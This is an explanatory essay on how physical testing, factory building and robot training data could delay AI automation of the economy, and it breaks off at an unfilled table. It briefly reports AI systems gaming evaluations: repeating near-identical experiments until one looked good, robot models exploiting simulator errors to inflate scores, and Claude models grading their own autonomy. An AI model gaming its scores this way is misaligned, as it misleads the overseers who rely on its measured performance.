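# How long physical testing and factory building could delay AI-driven automation of the economy

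## What is being delayed, and how the delay is measured

Work divides roughly into cognitive work, which a person could do through a computer (programming, accounting, designing a bridge), and physical work, which requires physical movement in a particular place (pouring the bridge's concrete, lifting a patient). Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far advanced much faster at cognitive work. The physical lag is the time between AI being able to do nearly all cognitive work and machines doing most physical work. Published views on its length range from months to decades, partly because people measure different intervals.

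The lag exists because a developer can simply copy a program, whereas someone has to design and test a robot, buy the parts, assemble them and install the machine where it will work. Most of those steps must be repeated for each additional robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, production would take time to catch up. The research group Forethought argues similarly in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it labels a rough note, that a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies in parallel, whereas millions of humanoid robots would take years to make even after someone had perfected the first. A complex factory also takes longer to build from scratch than an AI system takes to train.

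Forethought also expects AI to master physical tasks later than office work, because physical tasks are more varied and data on them is expensive to gather, while office work produces documents that AI can train on. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. Forethought puts the doubling time at about two years for computing power per dollar and at a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms. For robot technology, it guesses one to four years.

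Research would speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect abundant AI labour to help most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Robotics needs both reasoning or simulation and slow or expensive experiments. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticises accounts of very fast AI progress for assuming that a superintelligent system would "solve robotics" without naming the problems it would have to solve.

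### Start points and end points

Forecasters measure the delay from different starting points. One is research automation, when AI systems can do AI research without human researchers. Another is AI that can do all remote work, meaning any job a person could do from a laptop; this comes closest to the start of the physical lag. A third is the first robot, humanoid or not, that can do most of a human worker's manual tasks at useful speed and reliability. Denain and Rivière use this late starting point. They assume the robot exists and estimate how fast factories could produce it, so their figures exclude the time needed to develop a working robot.

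Even a single start event can be hard to date. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposes a test on her blog Planned Obsolescence: remove all the humans from a sector and see what happens to its output.

- **Adequacy:** output falls by less than 100%, so the machines can at least limp along alone. Farming has never reached this point, for all its tractors.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the humans.
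- **Supremacy:** output would rise without the humans, as in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down.

Cotra's own earlier definition of full automation of AI research requires somewhat more than parity. The definition is met if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. She writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

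The end points differ at least as much. A million robots is a small number beside the billions of people who do physical work. Having machines do most physical work is a far more demanding end point. A doubling of industrial output is an odder choice, because it might need hardly any robots. Forethought describes an early phase in which AI directs human workers, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones, and estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of two for better workers by three for better-run firms and two for office workers moving into manual jobs, then rounds down. These factors are rough, but even if the total increase were only a quarter as large, output could double before the first capable robot arrives.

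Cotra has also proposed a stricter end point, self-sufficient AI, in which AI systems and the factories, mines, chip plants and robots they depend on run with no human input. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she calls it nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Machines could do most of an economy's physical work for years without reaching this end point, because it can't be met while even a few necessary jobs can only be done by people.

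An invented forecast shows how much the choice affects the measured delay. Suppose AI systems take over AI research in January 2029 and can do all remote work by January 2030. The first capable robot follows in July 2031, when manufacturers already make a million robot bodies a year that can run the new software. Output stays flat for nine months while new factories are built, then doubles every nine months. On these assumptions, the millionth capable robot is built in June 2032. The billionth, a crude stand-in for machines doing most physical work, follows in August 2039, if none wear out in the meantime.

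| Clock starts at | To a million robots | To a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation (January 2029) | 3.5 years | 10.6 years |
| AI does all remote work (January 2030) | 2.5 years | 9.6 years |
| First capable robot (July 2031) | just under 12 months | 8.1 years |

Two people can agree about every event in this forecast and still report delays of "months" and "a decade", depending on which interval they measure. The physical lag itself is the 9.6 years in the middle row.

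### Latency and doubling time

The forecast above contains two kinds of delay. Latency is a fixed wait before new capacity produces anything, such as the nine months for a factory. Doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity, such as yearly robot output, becomes twice as large. If output starts at N₀ a year and has to reach N₁, with latency L and doubling time d, the total time is

T = L + d × log₂(N₁ / N₀)

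where the logarithm counts the doublings. Denain and Rivière put humanoid production in 2025 at about 16,000. Ten million a year would be 625 times as many. Nine doublings multiply a quantity by 512 and ten by 1,024, so a factor of 625 takes about 9.3. At six months per doubling, which is roughly the recent pace for humanoids, that makes 4.6 years. At twelve months it makes 9.3 years. (Denain and Rivière distrust the faster pace, since it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.)

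Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China, if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Adding this latency raises the 4.6 years to a little over five in China and at least 6.6 in the West, and the 9.3 years to about ten in China and at least 11.3 in the West. Adding the whole wait is pessimistic, because it assumes that growth stops until the new factories open. Denain and Rivière claim only that output cannot grow much above its current trend during the wait, so existing growth would continue and only the acceleration would be delayed.

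Under this formula, the estimate is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than in the starting figure. If the true starting figure were 32,000 humanoids a year instead of 16,000, reaching the target would take one fewer doubling, saving six or twelve months depending on the doubling time. Each month of error in the doubling time, however, changes the total by 9.3 months, because the target is 9.3 doublings away. Latency matters more when fewer doublings are needed. Going from 16,000 to 64,000 a year takes two doublings, or one year at the fast pace, and a two-year wait for a Western factory would triple that to three years.

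Latency can recur. A company that starts twenty factories on the same day waits for all of them together. But if each wave of factories needs machines that the previous wave made, the wait returns with every doubling, and growth can't go faster than construction allows. Forethought compares what a tireless robot could earn with what it costs to make, which suggests that robots could pay for their own replacement in about five months. To double the robot population that fast, however, factories that now take one to two years to build would have to go up in weeks, and Forethought lengthens its estimate partly for that reason.

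### Serial work, capital stock and learning curves

Parallel work can be split among more workers and finished sooner. Serial work has to happen in sequence, so nobody can inspect a bearing after a year of wear until the year has passed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a project that doesn't get faster limits the speed-up of the whole. If 90% of a project's time is thinking that AI makes a hundred times faster, and 10% is physical testing that stays as slow as before, the project takes 0.10 + 0.90/100, or about 11%, of its old time. That makes it about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster. The AI company Anthropic has met the same effect in software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code became the constraint once the company's AI model, Claude, wrote most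 of it.

Capital stock is the total of machines, buildings and infrastructure that exist at a given moment, not what they produce in a year. Stock and output are easy to confuse when counting robots, because "ten million robots" can mean the number that exist or the number built in a year.

A learning curve is the observed tendency of unit cost to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forethought cites an estimate that, across the whole economy, costs halve with every three doublings, or fall about 21% per doubling. At that rate, nine doublings would bring the cost of a $100,000 robot down to $12,500. Forethought's only figure specific to robots is that costs halve with every doubling. It comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish the raw data.

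### Research automation in late 2026

Neither of the two laboratories that publish detailed measurements claims to have reached research automation. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity.

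In a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that runs finished models. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to people.

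Anthropic grades its own work on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This corresponds to level 4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The grades deserve some suspicion because Claude models assigned them. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and the models investigated how staff had done them before assigning the levels.

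Outside checks also have gaps. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so nobody else can check the figure properly.

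The most direct test comes from Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave two AI models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that neither had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements that came from repeating near-identical experiments until one looked good. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still didn't match its gains. The test covers only one technique from one paper, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving. But the result fits the laboratories' own numbers better than it might seem, because an agent can finish half of the short tasks it receives and still fail at a whole project.

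Cotra thinks adequacy in AI research is very close and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had already been reached. She doubts anyone could tell, since no company would hand its research over to AI systems as soon as they were barely able to do it.

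## How waiting for physical experiments limits faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the researchers spend 40% of that time waiting for test results. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take four years, making it 2.5 times as fast. If someone also halved the length of every test, it would take two years.

This is Amdahl's law applied to research. Let w be the share of the original time that goes on waiting, s the factor by which AI speeds up everything else, and k the factor by which the tests themselves get faster. Then

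speed-up = 1 / (w/k + (1 − w)/s)

If physical tests take up four years of a ten-year project (w = 0.4), thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to 4.6 years, and thinking a hundred times as fast shortens it to 4.06. The second tenfold speedup saves only about half a year, while halving the time spent on tests saves two years. A developer with abundant AI labour would therefore do well to use much of it to make the tests shorter or fewer.

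Nobody knows w accurately for a whole field, but the interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) give a rough idea for AI research. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, which multiplies the cognitive labour by 900. The researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments take time to run. If the extra labour made everything except unavoidable waiting 900 times as fast, those guesses would imply that waiting takes up about 5% to 50% of the time. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own contacts. The researchers' experiments also run on computers, so they don't involve waiting for anything to grow or wear out.

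Thirty copies of a researcher aren't equivalent to one researcher who thinks thirty times as fast, either. Extra copies can run more tests in parallel, but this doesn't by itself shorten the serial testing time, which is the number of rounds that must run in sequence multiplied by the length of each round. The four years of waiting might be eight six-month rounds, each building on the results of the last. A thousand more test rigs would help only if testing more designs per round reduced the number of rounds needed.

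### Ways to shorten the waiting

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* includes most of the known ways to cut testing time. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They illustrate the same limit with a shopping trip in which only the travelling gets faster, but they think the comparison is too gloomy because a clever enough researcher can also work on the part that is still slow.

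Running tests in parallel works well when researchers can list the candidates in advance. Suppose a design depends on ten yes-or-no choices that all affect one another, and each round of testing settles one. A laboratory could finish in one round instead of ten by building all 1,024 combinations at once, but with twenty choices it would need more than a million prototypes. Researchers also think of some choices only after an earlier test has failed in an unexpected way.

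Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. Averaging a hundred crude tests cuts random error about tenfold, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share, such as one caused by a test chamber that never gets as cold as the place where the machine will work.

A simulated test may take seconds, but it works only if the simulator includes whatever determines the outcome in reality, and in much of biology nobody can build such a simulator. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* points out that even *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, has hundreds of genes with unknown functions, and that biologists can't predict what a combination of mutations will do to it. Scaled-down tests have a similar weakness. One researcher Forethought interviewed warned that some AI techniques fail in small models and work in large ones.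 Training on human feedback, for instance, improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models could have rejected it.

Choosing experiments better reduces the number of tests needed. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result of every untried experiment and how uncertain each prediction is, and the software picks an experiment that looks either promising or informative. It needs the last result to choose the next experiment well, so it saves experiments partly by running them one after another. Language models could add knowledge of the field, if they take the results into account. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which Gupta and colleagues secretly shuffled the results that AI systems received. Some of the systems' choices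 of experiment didn't change. Getting results sooner doesn't help a system that ignores them, though more recent models may do better on this test.

Faster instruments shorten each round of experiments. Hur and Lee propose a metal-printing laboratory that would use quick, cheap measurements wherever these predict the results of slow, expensive ones well enough. A hardness test is quick, and within one family of alloys it gives a good idea of tensile strength, the pull at which the metal breaks. The test is unreliable when the metal contains hidden pores, because pressing on the surface doesn't detect them. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory and have no results yet. A faster instrument doesn't help much when the sample itself takes a long time to develop, such as a culture that needs a week to grow.

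A developer can also build for several possible outcomes at once and use whichever version works. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which carried one clock program that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't. This was easy because there were only two possibilities and both programs fit in the same satellite. Ten separate questions with two possible answers each would again give 1,024 combinations, and the method can't cover an outcome that nobody has imagined.

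The remaining option is to skip the test and trust the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers already do something like this with space probes, taking great care to get them right because experimenting on them is so expensive. The example supports their case less than it might seem to, because that care includes extensive testing on the ground, in chambers that imitate the vacuum and cold of space. If a skipped test would have caught a fault, the developer has to do an extra round of building later.

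### The ceiling on parallel research

Abundant AI researchers also have to find different useful things to do at the same time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds a growth model around this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The model starts from a difference between production and research. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as much of the same product, whereas a second research team repeating the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more valuable than one.

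Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns to adding researchers, but they set no limit on the pace of progress. If doubling the number of researchers raises that pace by 41%, then twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, raise it about a thousandfold, and a year's progress takes less than nine hours. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce each robot faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, and they'll probably need several rounds before the factory becomes more productive.

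Better tools could change that. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the whole factory much more quickly. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research, carry it out simultaneously and put the results back together. His software example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Effective research then depends on two inputs, the raw research effort R and the parallelization technology P, and the scarcer of them sets the limit:

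effective research = min(R, P)

To take invented numbers, suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and enough tools to keep them all busy. AI raises the number of researchers to 900,000, while better tools raise the number who can work usefully at once to 5,000. Effective research grows fivefold, and the other 895,000 researchers make no difference until the tools improve again.

What happens after automation depends on how fast P grows, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

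- **P grows at least as fast as research effort.** The ceiling never matters, and the conventional models' prediction of explosive growth survives.
- **P grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort.** Growth still becomes explosive, but it takes longer.
- **P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

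Trammell doesn't say which case is most likely and writes that the relevant quantity has barely been studied. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important limit. If so, past growth rates are a poor guide to the ceiling, because research seldom reached it. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

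The experiment would measure the ceiling for software, where both obstacles Trammell describes already exist. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers must avoid all having the same idea. They can't get around these obstacles by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every possible version would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. In physical research, the parallelization technology also has to include laboratories and test rigs, which take longer to copy than software.

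AI could still speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell notes that each system might develop better judgement about which experiments to run, or that developers might make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones. (At present they are much less varied, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.)

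*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more optimistic model. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning runaway growth, within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. But according to Trammell, the models that economists and AI forecasters have used so far leave out parallelization technology. The six years therefore look more like a lower bound than a forecast for anything that needs physical testing.

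### How long tests take in different fields

Tests can be slow because a chemical reaction or a disease takes time to progress, or because people are waiting for a machine, money or a permit. AI labour and investment can reduce delays caused by queues and lack of money much more than those caused by chemistry.

Medicine has some of the longest waits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals months, and experiments on people years, or decades for studies of long-term outcomes. Trials of a new drug usually run in three phases: several months to check its safety, up to two years to look for an effect, and one to four years to confirm it. Trials take this long partly because an illness has to run its course. Amodei attributes much of the rest of the time to the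 fact that most new drugs barely work. Weak effects do slow trials, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, and recruiting patients takes time and money.

The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough, which would mean that rules caused most of the wait. He doesn't explain how a two-month trial would have worked. A vaccine trial normally has to continue until enough volunteers have caught the disease, and the obvious way to shorten the trial is to infect people deliberately.

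An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, as machines deposit, pattern and etch its layers in hundreds of steps. The layers have to be added in order, so physics and chemistry set a minimum production time. Manufacturers keep expensive equipment as busy as they can, so wafers also spend much of their time waiting for a free machine, although urgent batches can go first. A chip that needs four attempts at three months each takes a year of factory time, and thinking faster between attempts barely changes that. Finding the faults in simulation before the first attempt could save nine months.

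Battery ageing is harder to speed up. If a full charge and discharge takes four hours, a test of 1,000 cycles takes 4,000 hours, or five and a half months. With more money, a laboratory can buy enough equipment to test thousands of cells at once, but each cell still takes five and a half months. Engineers can shorten the test by charging the cells faster or heating them. But heat can also speed up reactions that hardly occur in normal use, so the test may not show how the battery would normally age.

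Better instruments can greatly shorten tests of metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads. At 50 loads a second, ten million loads take a little over two days and a billion take 231 days. Ultrasonic machines apply about 20,000 loads a second, so a billion take 14 hours. But shaking metal that fast can heat it, and leaves almost no time for rust to form between loads. For a part that works in salt water, rust may matter more than the number of loads, in which case the test can't run faster than rust forms.

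Rocket flights last minutes or hours, so preparation and regulation account for almost all the time between them. SpaceX first flew its Starship rocket in April 2023. The second flight came seven months later, in November, after SpaceX had repaired the launch pad, modified the rocket and waited for a licence. The fifth and sixth flights, in October and November 2024, were only 37 days apart, because SpaceX had built rockets in advance and regulators had approved both flights together. A richer company with faster factories and a willing regulator could shorten the gap further, but more money would not shorten the wait to see whether a battery lasts fifteen years.

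### What automated laboratories have saved

Self-driving laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones, provide the best measurements of how far automation shortens the wait for experimental results. *Infrastructure First* (2026) puts the practical limit for organic synthesis by hand at about ten reactions a day, and cites reports that a robot biologist called Adam can start up to 1,000 experiments a day. But a laboratory can run a hundred times as many experiments and still need almost as many rounds of choosing experiments and waiting for their results.

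Researchers measure how well the software chooses experiments by its acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the software needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 of these factors from the published literature. They ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and were larger for problems with more variables.

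Most of the studies compare the software with random search or a fixed grid, which a competent scientist would beat, so they don't show that these laboratories make research six times as fast. Only one of the 33 factors comes from comparing an optimiser with people. In that simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, an easy problem with a single variable, the experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a harder test, in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists led for the first five experiments, but the optimiser's average passed theirs by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments, the optimiser had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

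Nineteen of the factors come from replaying tables of finished experiments, seven from computer models and only seven from new physical experiments. The new physical experiments are the most direct evidence and also the most favourable, with a median factor of 18. But three of them come from one line of work on the toughness of structures, and none compares the software with people. One of the toughness experiments gives a factor of 18 or 56, depending on which level of performance counts as the finish.

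A more serious problem for estimating delays is that the factor measures savings in experiments, not in time. Random search doesn't need feedback, so a laboratory can run all of its experiments at once. One battery study reports a factor of 5, so software might find with 20 cells what random search finds with 100. With the battery test that takes five and a half months, a laboratory can test all 100 cells side by side and finish in that time. If the software tests its 20 cells in five batches of four, it uses 80 fewer cells but takes more than two years, which is almost two years longer. If the test took an hour, the software would add only four hours, so using fewer cells would clearly be better.

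In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), which announced a study with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots in Boston tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six months, they completed six rounds and tested 29,527 mixtures. The best new mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, about 40% less than the best published method, which had cost $698.

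Each reaction needs about 20 hours of incubation. If all the mixtures in a round had incubated side by side, six rounds would have needed only about five days of incubation out of the six months. Staff also had to prepare and load the chemicals, find the extra ones GPT-5 requested and fix solutions that were forming solids. When the laboratory was busy, samples could stay in the incubator longer than planned. A better-organised laboratory could presumably complete six rounds much faster.

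GPT-5 had help in achieving the 40% saving. After the third round, the scientists switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the cell extract. They then gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous record, and performance jumped in the fourth round. No human team chose mixtures for the same robots, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5.

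The project's small-scale tests also ranked mixtures differently from its larger ones. The robots screened the mixtures in plates with 384 tiny wells, and the scientists retested the best ones in larger tubes. Of the six leading mixtures, the cheapest in tubes made the least protein in the plates, 0.29 grams per litre. The one that made the most in the plates, 0.78 grams per litre with a wide margin of error, came second to last in the tubes. The mixtures differed little in the tubes, but a laboratory that relied on the plates alone would have ranked them badly. Smith and colleagues suspect the reactions get different amounts of oxygen in the two containers.

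*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a larger time saving in a search for a catalyst to make propylene. An automated laboratory found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks for conventional work. This was also a joint effort, because chemists could inspect the software's model of the problem and correct it by hand. The twelvefold saving depends on the 60-week estimate, since nobody carried out the conventional search.

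Checking results can take longer than producing them, and fast experiments are of limited use if people then disagree for years about what was made. A-Lab, which makes solid materials, is one of the best-known automated laboratories. *MatOS* (2026) reports that a correction to the A-Lab study appeared in 2026, concerning the identification of the materials and whether they were new.

The instruments and the range of conditions searched also limit what such a laboratory can learn. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the laboratory can establish that a particular sample has a particular property, but not that the explanation holds outside that range. The laboratory also won't notice a kind of failure that none of its instruments measure. For example, a battery laboratory that measures only capacity could spend months improving a cell that slowly swells.

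### How many experiments a superhuman AI would need

Today's optimisers are much simpler than the AI that Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so the acceleration factors can't show how far the number of rounds could fall. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He still expects the outside world to limit its speed. Experiments on cells, animals and hardware take time, and many have to build on earlier ones, so a large project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce.

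Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is even open to fitting a thousand years into the same period, but very sceptical of fitting a hundred years into one. Both would mean progress at least a hundred times as fast as today, but the longer period allows more rounds of work. Amodei allows about a year to take a drug from start to finish, so ten years leave room for ten attempts in sequence and one year for only one. He also expects a massive amount of work to run in parallel, but this delay would stay fixed.

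His optimism about biology rests largely on that parallelism. He believes that most of the important discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds of them at once. The rate of discovery can then rise tenfold even if no single discovery arrives much sooner. Developing a robot that can do most manual work benefits less from working in parallel, because the robot's hands, motors and software have to work together, and changing one of them may mean testing the others again. Biology as a whole could therefore speed up tenfold while the development of a particular machine speeds up much less.

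Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast minds would have to wait for experiments, but think the constraint is much weaker than it seems. They picture a civilisation of brilliant people thinking at 10,000 times human speed, for whom a 20-hour incubation would feel like about 23 years. These people would surely spend some of that time looking for a better experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years and finished two years early. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment.

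That history supports both sides. If the project had started with its final methods, it could have finished in a fraction of the time, and faster thinkers might have invented those methods sooner. But inventing them took experiments too, and the project finished in 13% less time than scheduled. Amodei would agree with much of this. He expects AI to find ways around the limits over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells, and says the question is how fast that happens.

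Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei mainly about how much a superhuman AI could work out from existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein, who completed his general theory of relativity in 1915 but had to wait until 1919 for eclipse observations to confirm one of its new predictions. They think the wait delayed nothing important, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and careful thinkers could see that it was right. Amodei cites present-day particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

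Both examples are sound, but their fields have very different amounts of relevant data. Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit precisely before Einstein needed the measurements. A new robot joint requires data on wear, which doesn't yet exist for a joint that an AI has just designed. The AI could learn a good deal from similar joints. It could also make the new joint stronger than necessary, accepting extra weight and cost, so that production could start before the long tests had finished. If the joint then failed in a way that the older joints never had, every robot already built would need repairs.

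## Training and testing robots outside simulation

A robot control model is a program that takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the shoes on the rack", and computes the robot's next few movements. A welding robot in a car plant doesn't need one, because identical doors arrive in the same place and it can follow a fixed script. For a robot that has to work in unfamiliar rooms, developers train a neural network on examples, as they do with language models. But the internet contains trillions of words and almost no recordings of robot motor commands, so developers have to produce much of the data themselves.

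### How developers train a control model

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and the motor commands. The recordings contain exactly what the model has to learn, but every hour of recording occupies a robot and an operator. The electronics company Xiaomi writes in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) that the data also tend to be repetitive, covering a narrow range of tasks and places.

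Xiaomi collected most of its own data without robots. People carried handheld grippers and cameras through homes, shops, factories and offices, and recorded more than 100,000 hours of work. An AI model took about two weeks to describe in words how the gripper and the objects moved in every short clip. The control model learned from these clips which movements lead from one arrangement of objects to another. Xiaomi then trained it on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from robots, so that it could steer robot arms and follow ordinary commands.

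Ordinary video of people working is easier still to collect, but it doesn't include motor commands. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot handles this in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) by splitting the model in two. One part learns from 39,000 hours of video to predict how the scene should look next. The other learns which movements would turn the present scene into the predicted one, using 32,000 hours of robot recordings that include failed attempts. AgiBot then trains both parts together on 30,000 hours of data that include instructions, images and movements.

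Training on human video helps real robots perform better. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots' scores on manual tasks rose steadily as the developers increased the first-person video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model trained on 14,618 hours of robot data succeeded at least once on 10 of 20 tasks. Adding about 46,000 hours of human video raised that to 16, although the gains on hard tasks began to level off.

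The last step is practice, in which the robot attempts the task, a person steps in when it goes wrong, and the developers retrain the model on the results. On the four tasks in *HELP* (2026), repeating this process more than doubled the success rate and the number of tasks completed per hour in most cases.

### Why simulated skills fail on real robots

Training in simulation might avoid this labour, because one computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time. It has worked very well for some kinds of movement. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) credits simulation with enabling four-legged robots to cross rough ground and drones to beat human champions at racing. Handling objects is harder to simulate, mainly because contact is hard to model.

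When a gripper closes on something, the materials deform, friction changes with speed, and the surfaces can switch between sticking and slipping. Calculating all of this accurately would be too slow, so simulators treat contact as a few points with simplified friction. Small errors then have large effects. Two fingers that each press with force F can hold a weight of up to 2μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator sets μ at 0.5 but the real packaging has 0.3, pressing with 10 newtons per finger holds about a kilogram in simulation but only 600 grams in reality, so the robot drops an 800-gram jar that it could hold in simulation. A model can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, which inflates its simulated score.

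Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a rigid block's position and orientation, but a towel can bend at thousands of points and its layers rub against one another. According to *SimWeaver* (2026), simulated grippers often pass through thin fabric or hold it in ways no real gripper could. Its developers work around this by not checking for collisions between layers of cloth right next to the gripper, then untangling the layers before they leave that zone. This is physically wrong, but they found no measurable harm when they moved skills learned in simulation to real robots.

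A simulator doesn't have to be accurate if the robot can tolerate its errors. The usual way to achieve this is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the friction, lighting and weights so widely during training that reality falls within the range. This method can't cover effects that the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, heat and battery behaviour among the things that simulators usually ignore or simplify.

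Simulated scores can also mislead developers about what to improve. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained a model on simulated demonstrations and tested it directly on a real robot that picked up objects. Adding more demonstrations improved results both in simulation and on the real robot. Adding more kinds of object kept raising the simulated score, but the real robot soon stopped improving.

### How well robots do in unfamiliar places

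AgiBot's experiment is one of the broadest tests of how robots' real-world performance grows with training data. It used 100 tasks, such as pouring, stacking and closing drawers, with ten attempts at each, in rooms and lighting and with objects that were all new to the model. AgiBot repeated the test with four amounts of joint training data and on two robots, one of which supplied over half of the data and the other less than 2%.

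| Joint training data | Success, main robot | Success, second robot |
|---|---|---|
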